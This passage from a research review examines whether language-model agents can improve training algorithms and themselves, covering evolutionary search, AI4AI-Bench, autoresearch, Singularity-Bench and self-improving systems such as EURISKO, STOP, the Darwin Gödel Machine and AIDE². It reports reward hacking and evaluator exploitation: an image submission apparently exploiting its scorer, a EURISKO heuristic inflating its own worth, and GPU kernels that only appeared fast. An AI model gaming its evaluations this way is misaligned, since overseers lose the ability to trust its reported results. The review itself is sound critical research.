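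*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) replies that these baselines do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any of the domains tested. This is correct, but the original claim was weaker. It was that in every setting at least one baseline matched a purpose-built system, which can be true even if the baselines lose to another. On the problem about sets, for instance, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve and lost to AlphaEvolve.

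Beck and colleagues propose a simple method, Hill Sampling, which asks the model for hundreds of edits to the best program so far, keeps the best result and repeats. It slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published results on circle packing, after about 7,200 proposals, and on Erdős's problem, after about 36,000. It also did better than repeatedly editing the original program on circle packing, but the two methods did equally well on the problem about sets. On Erdős's problem, Beck and colleagues tried adding more parents, diverse examples, separate populations and feedback from running the code, but none of these gave a significant advantage.

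The two papers therefore agree that much of the added complexity is unnecessary, but Hill Sampling gives a reason to keep evolution's core step of building on the best result. Some designers still report gains from a more complex pipeline. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports that its evolutionary system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems with matched budgets. The best design probably varies by task, and some of the reported gains probably come from tuning a new system more carefully than its rivals.

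A language model wrote every candidate in these comparisons. The results suggest that the model accounts for most of the search's success, but testing this directly requires running the search without the model.

### Taking the language model away

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues at IBM (2026) looked for quantum error-correcting codes using a search guided by language models, alongside random search and a genetic algorithm. These codes spread information over many qubits so that a quantum computer can recover from errors. A useful code stores many qubits' worth of information and has a large distance, which is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the information undetected. A code with a distance of 2 can detect a single error but cannot correct it.

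The language models edited programs that generate codes of many sizes, so one edit could apply a pattern across all those sizes. At first the search converged on codes that store a lot of information but have a distance of only 2.

A fair comparison between search methods therefore requires reliable distance measurements, which were difficult to get here. In the first three campaigns, a quick test overestimated distances by a factor of up to 12, and one code with distance 2 initially appeared to have distance 20. Any method could win on such scores without finding better codes, whether or not a language model wrote its candidates. Lehman and colleagues' bug-repair test is easier to interpret because it measures only whether a mutation repaired the program.

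### Which models search well?

If a language model contributed only solutions it already knew, the models with the best first answers should also produce the best searches. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 15 models through the same evolutionary procedure on eight tasks, including route planning, packing and finding equations that fit data. They analysed about 72,000 candidates.

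Models with better first answers tended to finish higher, but models with nearly identical first answers could get very different final results. The more successful models made frequent small improvements and concentrated on a shrinking region of similar solutions, while the less successful ones kept jumping between very different ideas. The average novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its final result. Within a search, novelty helped only when the candidates stayed close together.

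Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a proposal beat its parents. A statistical model based on first-answer quality and edit size explained 20% of the variation, and adding this rate raised that to 37%. Part of this relationship is true almost by definition, since a search that improves more often will usually end higher. In a more convincing second experiment, they replaced some of a good searcher's proposals with those of a model that gave similar first answers but improved on its parents less often. As the share of replacements rose, results got steadily worse on the route-planning and packing tasks, and less consistently worse on a prompt-improvement task.

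Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that swapping models can change more than the rate of improvement. Their ranking is also out of date because they used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. More generally, they found that skill at answering a question is partly separate from skill at improving an answer, so a more capable model is not automatically a better searcher.

### Knowledge, better changes and the search space

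A language model could help a search by supplying good designs learned in training, by proposing better changes to the current design, or by altering the search space so that the search can reach better designs.

There is good evidence that knowledge helps. Independent sampling cannot learn from earlier scores, so its success has to come from the model's training and the prompt. Expert hints also make a difference. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports that ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result for circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes advice on where to place large and small circles. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. Three runs are few, and Beck and colleagues found that Hill Sampling did just as well on this problem without the initial hints and code. On Erdős's problem, however, removing the starting code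 made Hill Sampling's results much worse.

The evidence that models choose better changes is also fairly good, but it varies more by task. It includes Lehman and colleagues' bug repairs, the model-swapping experiment, and Hill Sampling's advantage on circle packing, where building on the best program beat starting from the original each time. The tie on the problem about sets shows that this advantage can vanish when the model cannot find a productive direction.

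Changing the search space can produce larger gains than changing the search method, but people have usually been the ones to change it. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Two sampling baselines and ShinkaEvolve also reached 0.3521. Researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget.

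The problem about sets shows how a badly chosen starting point can limit a search. The starting code searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. With this code, Hill Sampling reached about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. It reached 99% after Beck and colleagues removed the code, told the model that good sets are sparse, and switched to a different model with more running time. Because they changed several things at once, the hint may not account for all of the improvement.

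Finding a good formulation can take people a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the commercial service includes the language models, the program database and the prompt builder, but the customer supplies the evaluator.

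Language models make very large spaces practical to search. Blind searches struggle in such spaces because most random candidates are useless. A language model can write in an ordinary programming language and still produce mostly sensible programs. People no longer have to list the permitted operations and mutations in advance, although they still define the problem and decide what counts as success.

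### Does published knowledge limit what a search can find?

A model trained on published work may keep proposing familiar ideas. Peran and colleagues say there is debate about the extent to which searches using such models can find genuinely new algorithms.

The results so far rule out the simplest version of this worry, that a model can only repeat solutions from its training data. The training data for the Gemini 2.5 models in the sampling experiments ended in January 2025, months before Google published AlphaEvolve's results, yet sampling in rounds matched or beat those results on four of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve also used familiar techniques to improve a program that then found matrix multiplication methods nobody had published. Its changes to the program included AdamW, random noise in the gradients and a penalty that pushes numbers towards whole or half values.

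The search for quantum codes is a clearer example of a search returning to known ideas. In the first three campaigns, 87 of the 154 formulas that the search produced belonged to one family, equivalent to a known construction that the prompts had not mentioned. These 87 formulas gave only 12 distinct codes, all with a distance of 2 or 4. The models may have drawn on their training, or the search's faulty scores may have favoured the easiest way of storing many qubits. The search needed different starting programs to find codes with a distance of 12 or more.

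Cruz-Benito and colleagues still identified 99 distinct codes of the standard type, 97 of which were new as far as they knew. But apart from codes that split into smaller independent ones, none had a better overall score than the best earlier code of the same length. The search was therefore much better at filling gaps in a known family than at finding something better than that family.

On this evidence, published knowledge lets a search find more within a realistic budget, because the search does not have to rediscover basic techniques. It probably also makes some unfamiliar ideas less likely to come up. How much this matters for learning algorithms is unknown, because no experiment here compares models with and without access to particular parts of the literature.

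## Can today's AI agents improve a training algorithm?

An AI agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results without a person approving each step. In direct tests, agents often improve a training run. Most of the gains have come from faster code, better settings, better-chosen data and methods that people had already published. Agents less often change how the model learns, and none of the tests below shows that a learning rule invented by an agent still helps at the size of a frontier model.

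### AI4AI-Bench

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve a training algorithm. It gives them ten research repositories, each containing code that trains or modifies one kind of model. Many other tests of agents in machine learning don't require improving the algorithm. For instance, in the competitions that *Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses to evaluate a specially trained model, an agent builds a predictor for a given dataset and can leave the learning algorithm unchanged.

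An agent has four hours on one B300, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, to rewrite the code, and it can check its ideas against a quick proxy as often as it likes. The researchers then take only the source code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not use. They run and score the original code in the same way.

The ten tasks have different units, so the researchers convert every result to a common scale. A model with no useful information scores 0, the shipped algorithm scores 0.1 and the theoretical optimum scores 1. Above 0.1, the formula is

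score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement over the shipped result ÷ distance from the shipped result to the optimum)

On one task, the shipped method trains a model that follows 42.4% of instructions correctly, and the best submission trains one that follows 62.2%. The improvement is 19.8 points out of a possible 57.6, which gives a score of 0.41.

Chi and colleagues tested six models (three versions of GPT-5.6, two of Claude 5, and Kimi K3) at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250 over its five effort levels. In 124 attempts, the agent ended up with a worse algorithm than the one it started with.

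| Task and measure | Shipped | Best of 29 | Score of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on code: problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning on a puzzle: boards solved | 17.0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Learning from a larger model: competition maths solved | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.12 |
| Reward model: better answer identified | 74.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Preference training: instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.41 |
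| Image generation: rating by a scoring network | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| Unlearning: balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| Generating molecules: error (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.13 |
| Averaging 72 image models: accuracy | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| Pruning a language model: perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.42 |

Scores were very uneven. The puzzle and the pruning task account for 40% of the points in the study, and the other eight tasks average about 0.12. In fine-tuning, one attempt reached 13.8% and no other got past 12.8%. Of the 124 attempts below the baseline, about 60 nearly matched it, scoring at least 0.095, while 19 produced no usable model. Each configuration tried each task only once, so luck may explain many of the small differences.

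### Why the scores can mislead

Some successes look small because they are scored against an optimum that is out of reach. The pruning task involves deleting about 70% of the weights of a trained model, OPT-6.7B. The optimum is a perplexity of 1, which would require the model to predict every next word with certainty, but its perplexity is about 10.9 even before pruning. The best submission reached 13.0, which undid nearly nine-tenths of the damage from pruning on a log scale, yet it scored only 0.42. Likewise, no average of the 72 supplied image models could classify every picture correctly. Because of these unreachable optima, and because the study has no human attempts to compare with, a mean of 0.166 doesn't mean that agents found less than a tenth of the improvement that a good researcher could have found.

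Other features of the test make the agents look better than they are. The shipped code and the submissions have the same time limit but may use different amounts of compute. The shipped method for the puzzle stops after 46 minutes, although the limit is 12 hours. The shipped pruning method does no training, whereas the best submissions added some. Of the submissions that the researchers could classify, 96% changed how long training lasts or how often it saves a model. Such changes can improve an agent's result a lot without making the algorithm more efficient.

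The image score of 17.7 is suspicious for a different reason. Scoring networks of this kind are trained on people's ratings from 1 to 10, and the training process may maximise the score from the same network used in the final test. The submission probably produces images that exploit the scorer, so hiding the final test from the agent gave little protection on this task.

### Changing the run or changing how the model learns

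Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the changes in each submission into two kinds. Some affect only the training run, such as changes to its length, its learning rate or which saved model to keep. Others affect how the model learns, through the objective, the source of the correct answers, the update rule or the data. Of 263 submissions with classifiable changes, the 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141 that changed only the run.

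This gap of 0.1 doesn't show that changing how the model learns raises a score by 0.1, because stronger agents make such changes more often. Suppose strong agents always score 0.20 and weak ones 0.10, whatever they change, and each group makes 100 submissions. If 80 of the strong agents' submissions and 20 of the weak agents' change how the model learns, the submissions with such a change average 0.18 and the others average 0.12. That is a gap of 0.06, even though the change had no effect on any score.

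The gap has the same direction within four of the five models in this analysis, so differences between models probably don't fully explain it. But agents also choose what to submit. An agent whose new objective gets a poor proxy score can submit a change of learning rate instead, and that failure never enters the average. The averages also depend on the tasks, and are 0.182 and 0.128 without the puzzle. A causal test would take each successful submission, undo only the change to how the model learns and run it again.

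More reasoning effort made these changes more common. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of the increase in score occurred because agents at the lowest two settings more often failed to deliver a working model.

The submissions that solved the puzzle perfectly changed how the model learns, replacing reinforcement learning with imitation. The puzzle is Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The provided code uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The starting model solves only 12% of boards, so it rarely has a success to learn from, and GRPO raised its success rate to just 17%. The winning agents instead generated large numbers of boards,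 computed the best move at each step and trained the model to imitate those moves. One also let the model play and added to the training data the correct move for each position it reached, a 2011 method called DAgger.

This was good engineering judgement, and the rules allowed it. It worked because an ordinary program can solve small Sokoban boards. Developers use reinforcement learning mainly for problems where the correct next step is harder to supply, so the perfect score is not evidence of a better method for those problems.

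### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler setup. An agent edits a single file that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. It then starts again from the improved file.

Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and it found about 20 improvements in 700 experiments, according to Fortune (2026). He then applied all of them to a model twice as deep. They cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

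Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists the findings behind the saving. Attention was too diffuse because a normalisation step lacked a multiplier, and one set of weights had no regularization, the penalty that discourages overfitting. The agent also widened the span of text that some layers could use. It kept AdamW but adjusted its settings, along with the weight-decay schedule and the starting weights. Adding the missing multiplier is a small repair to the architecture, and most of the other changes are tuning.

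Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, which makes the result more impressive. But the code was still improving quickly. In one week of early 2026, the training time on the leaderboard of nanochat, the project the code belongs to, fell by 9%, from 3.04 hours to 2.76, mainly through lower-precision arithmetic and a larger batch size. The 11% saving was therefore about as large as the earlier gain from that one good week.

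Unlike many proxy results, the improvements carried over from five-minute tests to a run of about two hours on a larger network. But both models are tiny by current standards, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with another way of using the 700 experiments.

### Agents against classical tuners

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents with older tuning programs on the autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for about 300 five-minute tests, and the researchers repeated every search three times.

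The older programs use no knowledge of language models. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the draws that did well. TPE estimates where good settings are common and where bad ones are, then tries settings that resemble the good ones much more than the bad ones. Both tuned 14 numbers and options that a script had extracted from the training file, within ranges set by people. Some agents could change only those 14 settings, while others could rewrite the file freely.

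The measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to identify each byte of text given the model's predictions. Lower is better, and the starting file scores about 0.991.

| Method | Free to change | Best result (average of 3 searches) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Qwen, 27 billion parameters) | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
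| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole file | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen, 27 billion parameters | Whole file | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods outperform the agents. That is clearly right for agents limited to the 14 settings, which did worse than random choice. It is too strong for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent that could edit the whole file. It finished ahead of CMA-ES and 0.0002 behind TPE, a gap that is a small fraction of the spread between repeated searches. A fair reading is that a frontier model from early 2026, when allowed to rewrite the whole file, performed about as well as a classical method that tuned 14 settings.

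This suggests that settings account for most of the gain available on this task in five minutes of training. The design also favors the tuners, since 300 tests are enough to learn each setting's effect by trial. If each test took days, a model's prior knowledge of which settings work might matter more, but the study didn't examine this.

Centaur, at the top of the table, combines the two approaches. CMA-ES proposes every candidate. On 30% of the trials, a language model receives the proposal with a description of the current cloud and the recent results, and may substitute its own candidate. CMA-ES learns from every result, including the substitutes'. On one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and chose an attention pattern that needs less memory. The result was the best in that search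 up to that point.

With Opus 4.6, Centaur's lead over TPE is larger than the spread in either method's results, although three searches is a small sample. With the smaller Qwen model, the lead is within the noise. Giving the language model more control did not help. When Qwen made 80% of the proposals, the result was 0.9902, barely better than the starting file. The researchers conclude that CMA-ES should control most of the search. They also found that the smaller models had trouble keeping track of earlier trials. In some versions of the test, models chose from the 14 settings with the full history of trials in their prompts, yet their trials still ran out of memory about as often as randomly chosen ones.

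### Objectives written by language models

Tuning can't produce a new objective, but language models have written some. The best-known early case is DiscoPOP, from 2024. Its developers asked GPT-4 for new objectives for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. The standard objective, DPO, is

loss = log(1 + e^−z)

where z measures how much more strongly the model favours the better answer than it did before training. GPT-4 wrote candidate objectives as code, the developers trained a model with 7 billion parameters under each, and GPT-4 then received the scores and wrote more. The winner blends DPO's loss with a second known one, e^−z, in proportions that depend on z. It did about as well as DPO or somewhat better on tasks that the search had not used.

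This was a modest change to how the model learns, made at a model size that people use in practice. It mixed two formulas that were already in the literature. DPO is still in use, and it is the method that AI4AI-Bench's preference-training repository ships with in 2026.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports larger gains. Language models proposed ideas for training small models, an automated system turned the ideas into code and ran them, and an evolutionary search built on the results. On a reinforcement-learning task in mathematics, accuracy rose from 48.0% under the GRPO baseline to 69.4%. The models could change settings as well as the objective, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to a new learning rule. The paper also reports that the models often had meaningful algorithmic ideas, but that the search tended to stop improving early.

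### Building a training system from scratch

The models in these studies are at least a generation old. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September 2026. The agents had to build large parts of an AI developer's software without internet access, and the benchmark compared each result with an established human-built system on the same hardware. Three of the six tasks concern training, each with 12 hours on four GPUs.

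| Task and measure | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Human-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a language model: perplexity (lower is better) | 12.77 | 13.33 | 14.17 |
| Further training before a fixed reinforcement-learning stage: final accuracy | 31.9% | 17.8% | 17.5% |
| Reinforcement learning for coding: tasks solved | 53.3% | 53.0% | 53.9% |

In pre-training, Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system with half the training compute. Zhou and colleagues found from its code and records that it used a smaller model, replaced AdamW with Muon, halved the batch size to allow more updates, and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 40% of training. These are all known techniques. The researchers did not test each one separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

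The human-built system was also a weaker baseline than it sounds. It followed the published recipe for OLMo 2, an open language model trained on far more text than a 12-hour run can process. The researchers ran two OLMo configurations and kept the better one, but even that one lowered its learning rate only over the last 1.3% of the run. A specialist preparing for a 12-hour run would probably have changed that. Opus 5.5 therefore beat a good recipe designed for a much larger training run, which is a weaker result than beating an expert working on the same problem.

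The largest gain, in the second task, came from data. Opus 5.5 took 97% of its training text from worked reasoning, kept solutions whose answers it could verify, and put them in the format the later stage would grade. The human recipe spent more than half of its text on ordinary web pages and code. Some of the improvement consists of finishing answers within the length limit and stating them in the expected form. On the hardest of the three final tests, every system scored at or below chance.

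In reinforcement learning for coding, the three strongest agents roughly matched the human-built system. Opus 5.5 and the human-built system each solved 18 problems that the other missed. The agent wrote much of the surrounding software, but the learning rule was a version of GRPO. Building all this in 12 hours is a considerable achievement, but it is a weaker test of whether agents can invent training algorithms, because they won or drew by choosing well among methods they already knew.

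Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are much smaller than real frontier development. The pre-trained models in the best runs had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test the agents' choices on larger models.

### Faster training code

Differences between agents in the pre-training task came mostly from systems code, which determines how efficiently the hardware carries out calculations. The five agents that got compiled programs working on the new GPUs reached 795 to 923 trillion operations per second per GPU, while five others reached 307 to 513. The faster group could train on roughly twice as much text or use a model twice as large without changing the learning rule.

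The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. By May 2025, people had cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3 through 21 successive records, which included new optimizers, architecture changes and faster code. Agents tested that year often failed to reproduce those records, even with detailed hints. The execution-grounded search did better on a version of this task in 2026, and reduced the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. That was a large gain, but still far from what people had already achieved.

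Anthropic reports the steepest improvement, on an internal test in which a model tries to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Its best model achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic designed, ran and reported the test itself, so outsiders can't check how the models achieved these speedups. The test measures speed, so the gain comes from better systems code and is weak evidence of whether the same models could find a better objective or update rule.

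The 52-fold speedup also can't be carried over to frontier training, where engineers have already optimised the code heavily. If a program uses 40% of a chip's capacity, rewriting the same calculation can make it at most 2.5 times as fast. A 52-fold speedup of an unchanged calculation is possible only if the original code used less than 2% of the chip's capacity. Chi and colleagues make this point in general terms to explain why they test learning algorithms. Hardware limits the gains from faster code, but a better objective or update rule can keep reducing the compute that later training runs need.

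## Has any system become better at improving itself?

The agents in those tests rewrote training code for other models, and nothing they found changed the agents themselves. A few projects have instead let a program edit its own code. Most of these programs got better at their tasks, but there is little evidence that they got better at making improvements. Later versions were clearly better at this than earlier ones only where the first version was very crude.

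### The test for recursion

Han and colleagues' test for self-improving robots also suits these programs. An early and a late version of the improver each work on a copy of the same agent, with the same budget. The late version passes if its copy does better on independent tests. I would also pass the late version if it reached the same score using less of the budget.

To test whether a system has become better at improving itself, its early and late versions must be given the same starting agent to improve. Suppose an early version raises an agent's score from 40% to 50%, and a late version then raises it from 50% to 58%. The second gain is smaller, but the late version may still be the better improver, because it had to improve a stronger agent. A steadily rising score doesn't show that the improver is getting better either, because an improver that never changes can keep raising an agent's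 score for a long time, as AutoML-Zero's fixed mutations did.

A single pass shows one recursive gain. Sustained acceleration would require one pass after another down a line of versions, without the gains shrinking.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the first well-known program that rewrote its own methods of discovery. His earlier program AM, from 1976, explored elementary mathematics using about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as examining the extreme cases of a concept. It rediscovered prime numbers but later stopped producing good ideas. Lenat concluded that the heuristics, which AM could not change, suited the concepts it started with but not the ones it built later.

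EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983, treated heuristics as concepts like any other. Each heuristic was a record with separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how much it was worth. The program worked through an agenda of tasks, ran the relevant heuristics on each, and adjusted their worth according to the results. One heuristic could therefore operate on another. For instance, one heuristic made narrower versions of anything that was occasionally very useful but usually a waste of time, and it applied to heuristics as well as to mathematical concepts.

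EURISKO's best-known success was winning a 1981 national tournament of the wargame Traveller, in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget. Lenat ran the program overnight, using simulated battles to evaluate its designs, and each morning he went through the results and threw out the bad ideas. The winning fleet consisted mostly of small, slow, heavily armed ships. A new fleet won the next year under changed rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%.

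EURISKO's result was impressive, but it doesn't show whether the system had become better at improving itself. Lenat did not report comparing the original and evolved heuristics on the same problem for the same amount of time, and his own choices shaped the search throughout.

EURISKO also produced an early case of evaluator exploitation. Lenat found that one new heuristic had quickly reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. The heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he moved a small part of the code out of their reach.

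Lenat and John Seely Brown explained the stall in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM's mathematical concepts were short definitions in the programming language Lisp, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took much more code, and small changes to them mostly produced nonsense. Splitting each heuristic into separate entries helped for a while, because changing one entry often produced a sensible rule. But as the program moved into new territory, the notation suited its discoveries less and less, and people had to redesign it. Lenat also came to think that such programs knew too little to keep learning, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Researchers still disagree about what the stall implies for current systems.

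### STOP

Language models remove part of Lenat's obstacle because they can make sensible changes to long programs in ordinary code. The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP (Zelikman and colleagues, 2023), began as a short program that prompts a language model for several better versions of some code and keeps the best one. The researchers then gave the program its own code to improve.

"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)" used a language model to rewrite an "improver", a program that itself uses the model to improve code. It scored each new improver by how much it improved solutions to other problems, so the score directly measured skill at making improvements. With GPT-4, later improvers scored higher, and they had adopted known search methods such as genetic algorithms. The best improver also beat the original on problems not used to select it. With the weaker GPT-3.5, self-improvement made the average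 result worse.

STOP therefore comes close to passing the strict test, though on small puzzles and starting from a very simple improver. Only the harness changed, not the language model's weights, so Zelikman and colleagues did not call the result full recursive self-improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with benchmark tests. The system starts with one coding agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent joins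 the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later round may build something useful on it.

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench runs, did not change, and neither did the rules for keeping and choosing agents. The researchers suggest that such agents could one day rewrite the scripts that train their own models, but they left this for future work because of the compute it would take.

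In an ablation relevant to the strict test, Zhang and colleagues froze the self-modifying part, so that the original agent made every edit. The full system did better than this version on both benchmarks, which is evidence that later agents were better at editing agents than the first one was. But the first agent was deliberately minimal, which left many easy improvements for later ones to make. This interpretation also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state openly, that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself.

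Harness changes alone can raise scores much further. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports raising the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. The agents could rewrite their own code, but researchers designed the improvements to the search process, which decides what evidence the agents work from. In earlier systems of this family, an agent edits its code after examining one attempt at one task. Liu and colleagues added two kinds of edit, one based on an agent's attempts at several tasks and one based on two agents' attempts at the same task.

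### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made more of the improvement process editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure turns test results into instructions for the next edit. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The underlying models and the evaluation stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

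The researchers ran every method five times and reported medians. One pair of tasks involved predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. After 100 rounds, the full system scored 0.71 on the paper task and 0.37 on the robot task. With the meta agent frozen at its first version, the scores were 0 and 0.21.

The first agent scored 0, worse than a coin toss would on a yes-or-no question, because its answers were not in the format that the test required, and the frozen meta agent usually failed to fix this. The researchers acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning the format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks scored 0.59 and 0.35, and the full system's lead over it was not statistically significant.

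Their next experiment is the clearest application of the strict test so far. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They held each meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured the improvement in the task agents it produced. They also transferred the two parts of the hyperagents separately to find out which one produced the benefit.

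| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain in test score after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The evolved meta agent was much better at making improvements than the original in a domain new to both. It had acquired a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had helped, which are useful for almost any task. The two agents had the same number of rounds, though not necessarily the same amount of computation, and the test problems were separate from those used to select agents, so I would count this as a pass.

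This pass started from a very low baseline, however, because the original meta agent achieved nothing in a typical run. A longer experiment, in which the meta agents kept changing for 200 rounds, suggests that the advantage is mainly a head start. Runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.64, and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues argue that gains get harder near the top of the scale, and they take the higher median as support for the possibility that improvements compound. Five runs per method are too few to settle the question, and the researchers themselves write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

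### AIDE²

A start-up called Weco AI tested a system with a much stronger starting point. The newsletter The Innermost Loop, in *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), relayed the company's claim to the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement. Srikanth and colleagues, who work at Weco, give a fuller account in their September paper. All the results come from Weco, which used its own production agent for comparison.

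AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash tries to improve code for a set of tasks, such as training a predictor or solving a scheduling puzzle. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers both the model's output and running the agent's code. In the outer loop, another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the inner agent's harness. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on private data that the inner agent can't access. The private score mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had improved the visible score.

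In eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven succeeded, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs yielded two and four accepted rewrites. The final agent divides its effort among several strategies instead of always refining its best solution, and it works from short summaries instead of its full history. Its prompts were up to about 50 times shorter, which left more of a fixed budget for experiments.

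Selecting the best of many noisy scores exaggerates progress, so Weco also ran the agents on four outside benchmarks. Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Hand-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
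| Weather forecasting code (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains over the starting agent are real, but the comparison with the hand-tuned agent is less decisive. The improved agent's lead over the hand-tuned agent is well within the margin of error on research code and about equal to it on machine-learning competitions. The weather benchmark is a single task that each agent attempted three times. On the programming contests, the hand-tuned agent did no better than the stripped-down starting agent, so it was a weak standard there. The last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, clearly helped on only one of the four benchmarks.

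Reward hacking also fell, although the outer loop did not select for this. Weco's agents wrote GPU kernels that looked fast in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if less than half of the speedup survived or the kernel crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the hand-tuned agent. (The newsletter gave 63% and 34% in July.) There were only 38 cases, so the final agent's advantage over the hand-tuned one is three kernels. The measure also counts kernels that failed simply because the agent wrote them badly. A clearer good sign is that when a scoring script crashed on a single failed case, the system repaired the script instead of exploiting it.

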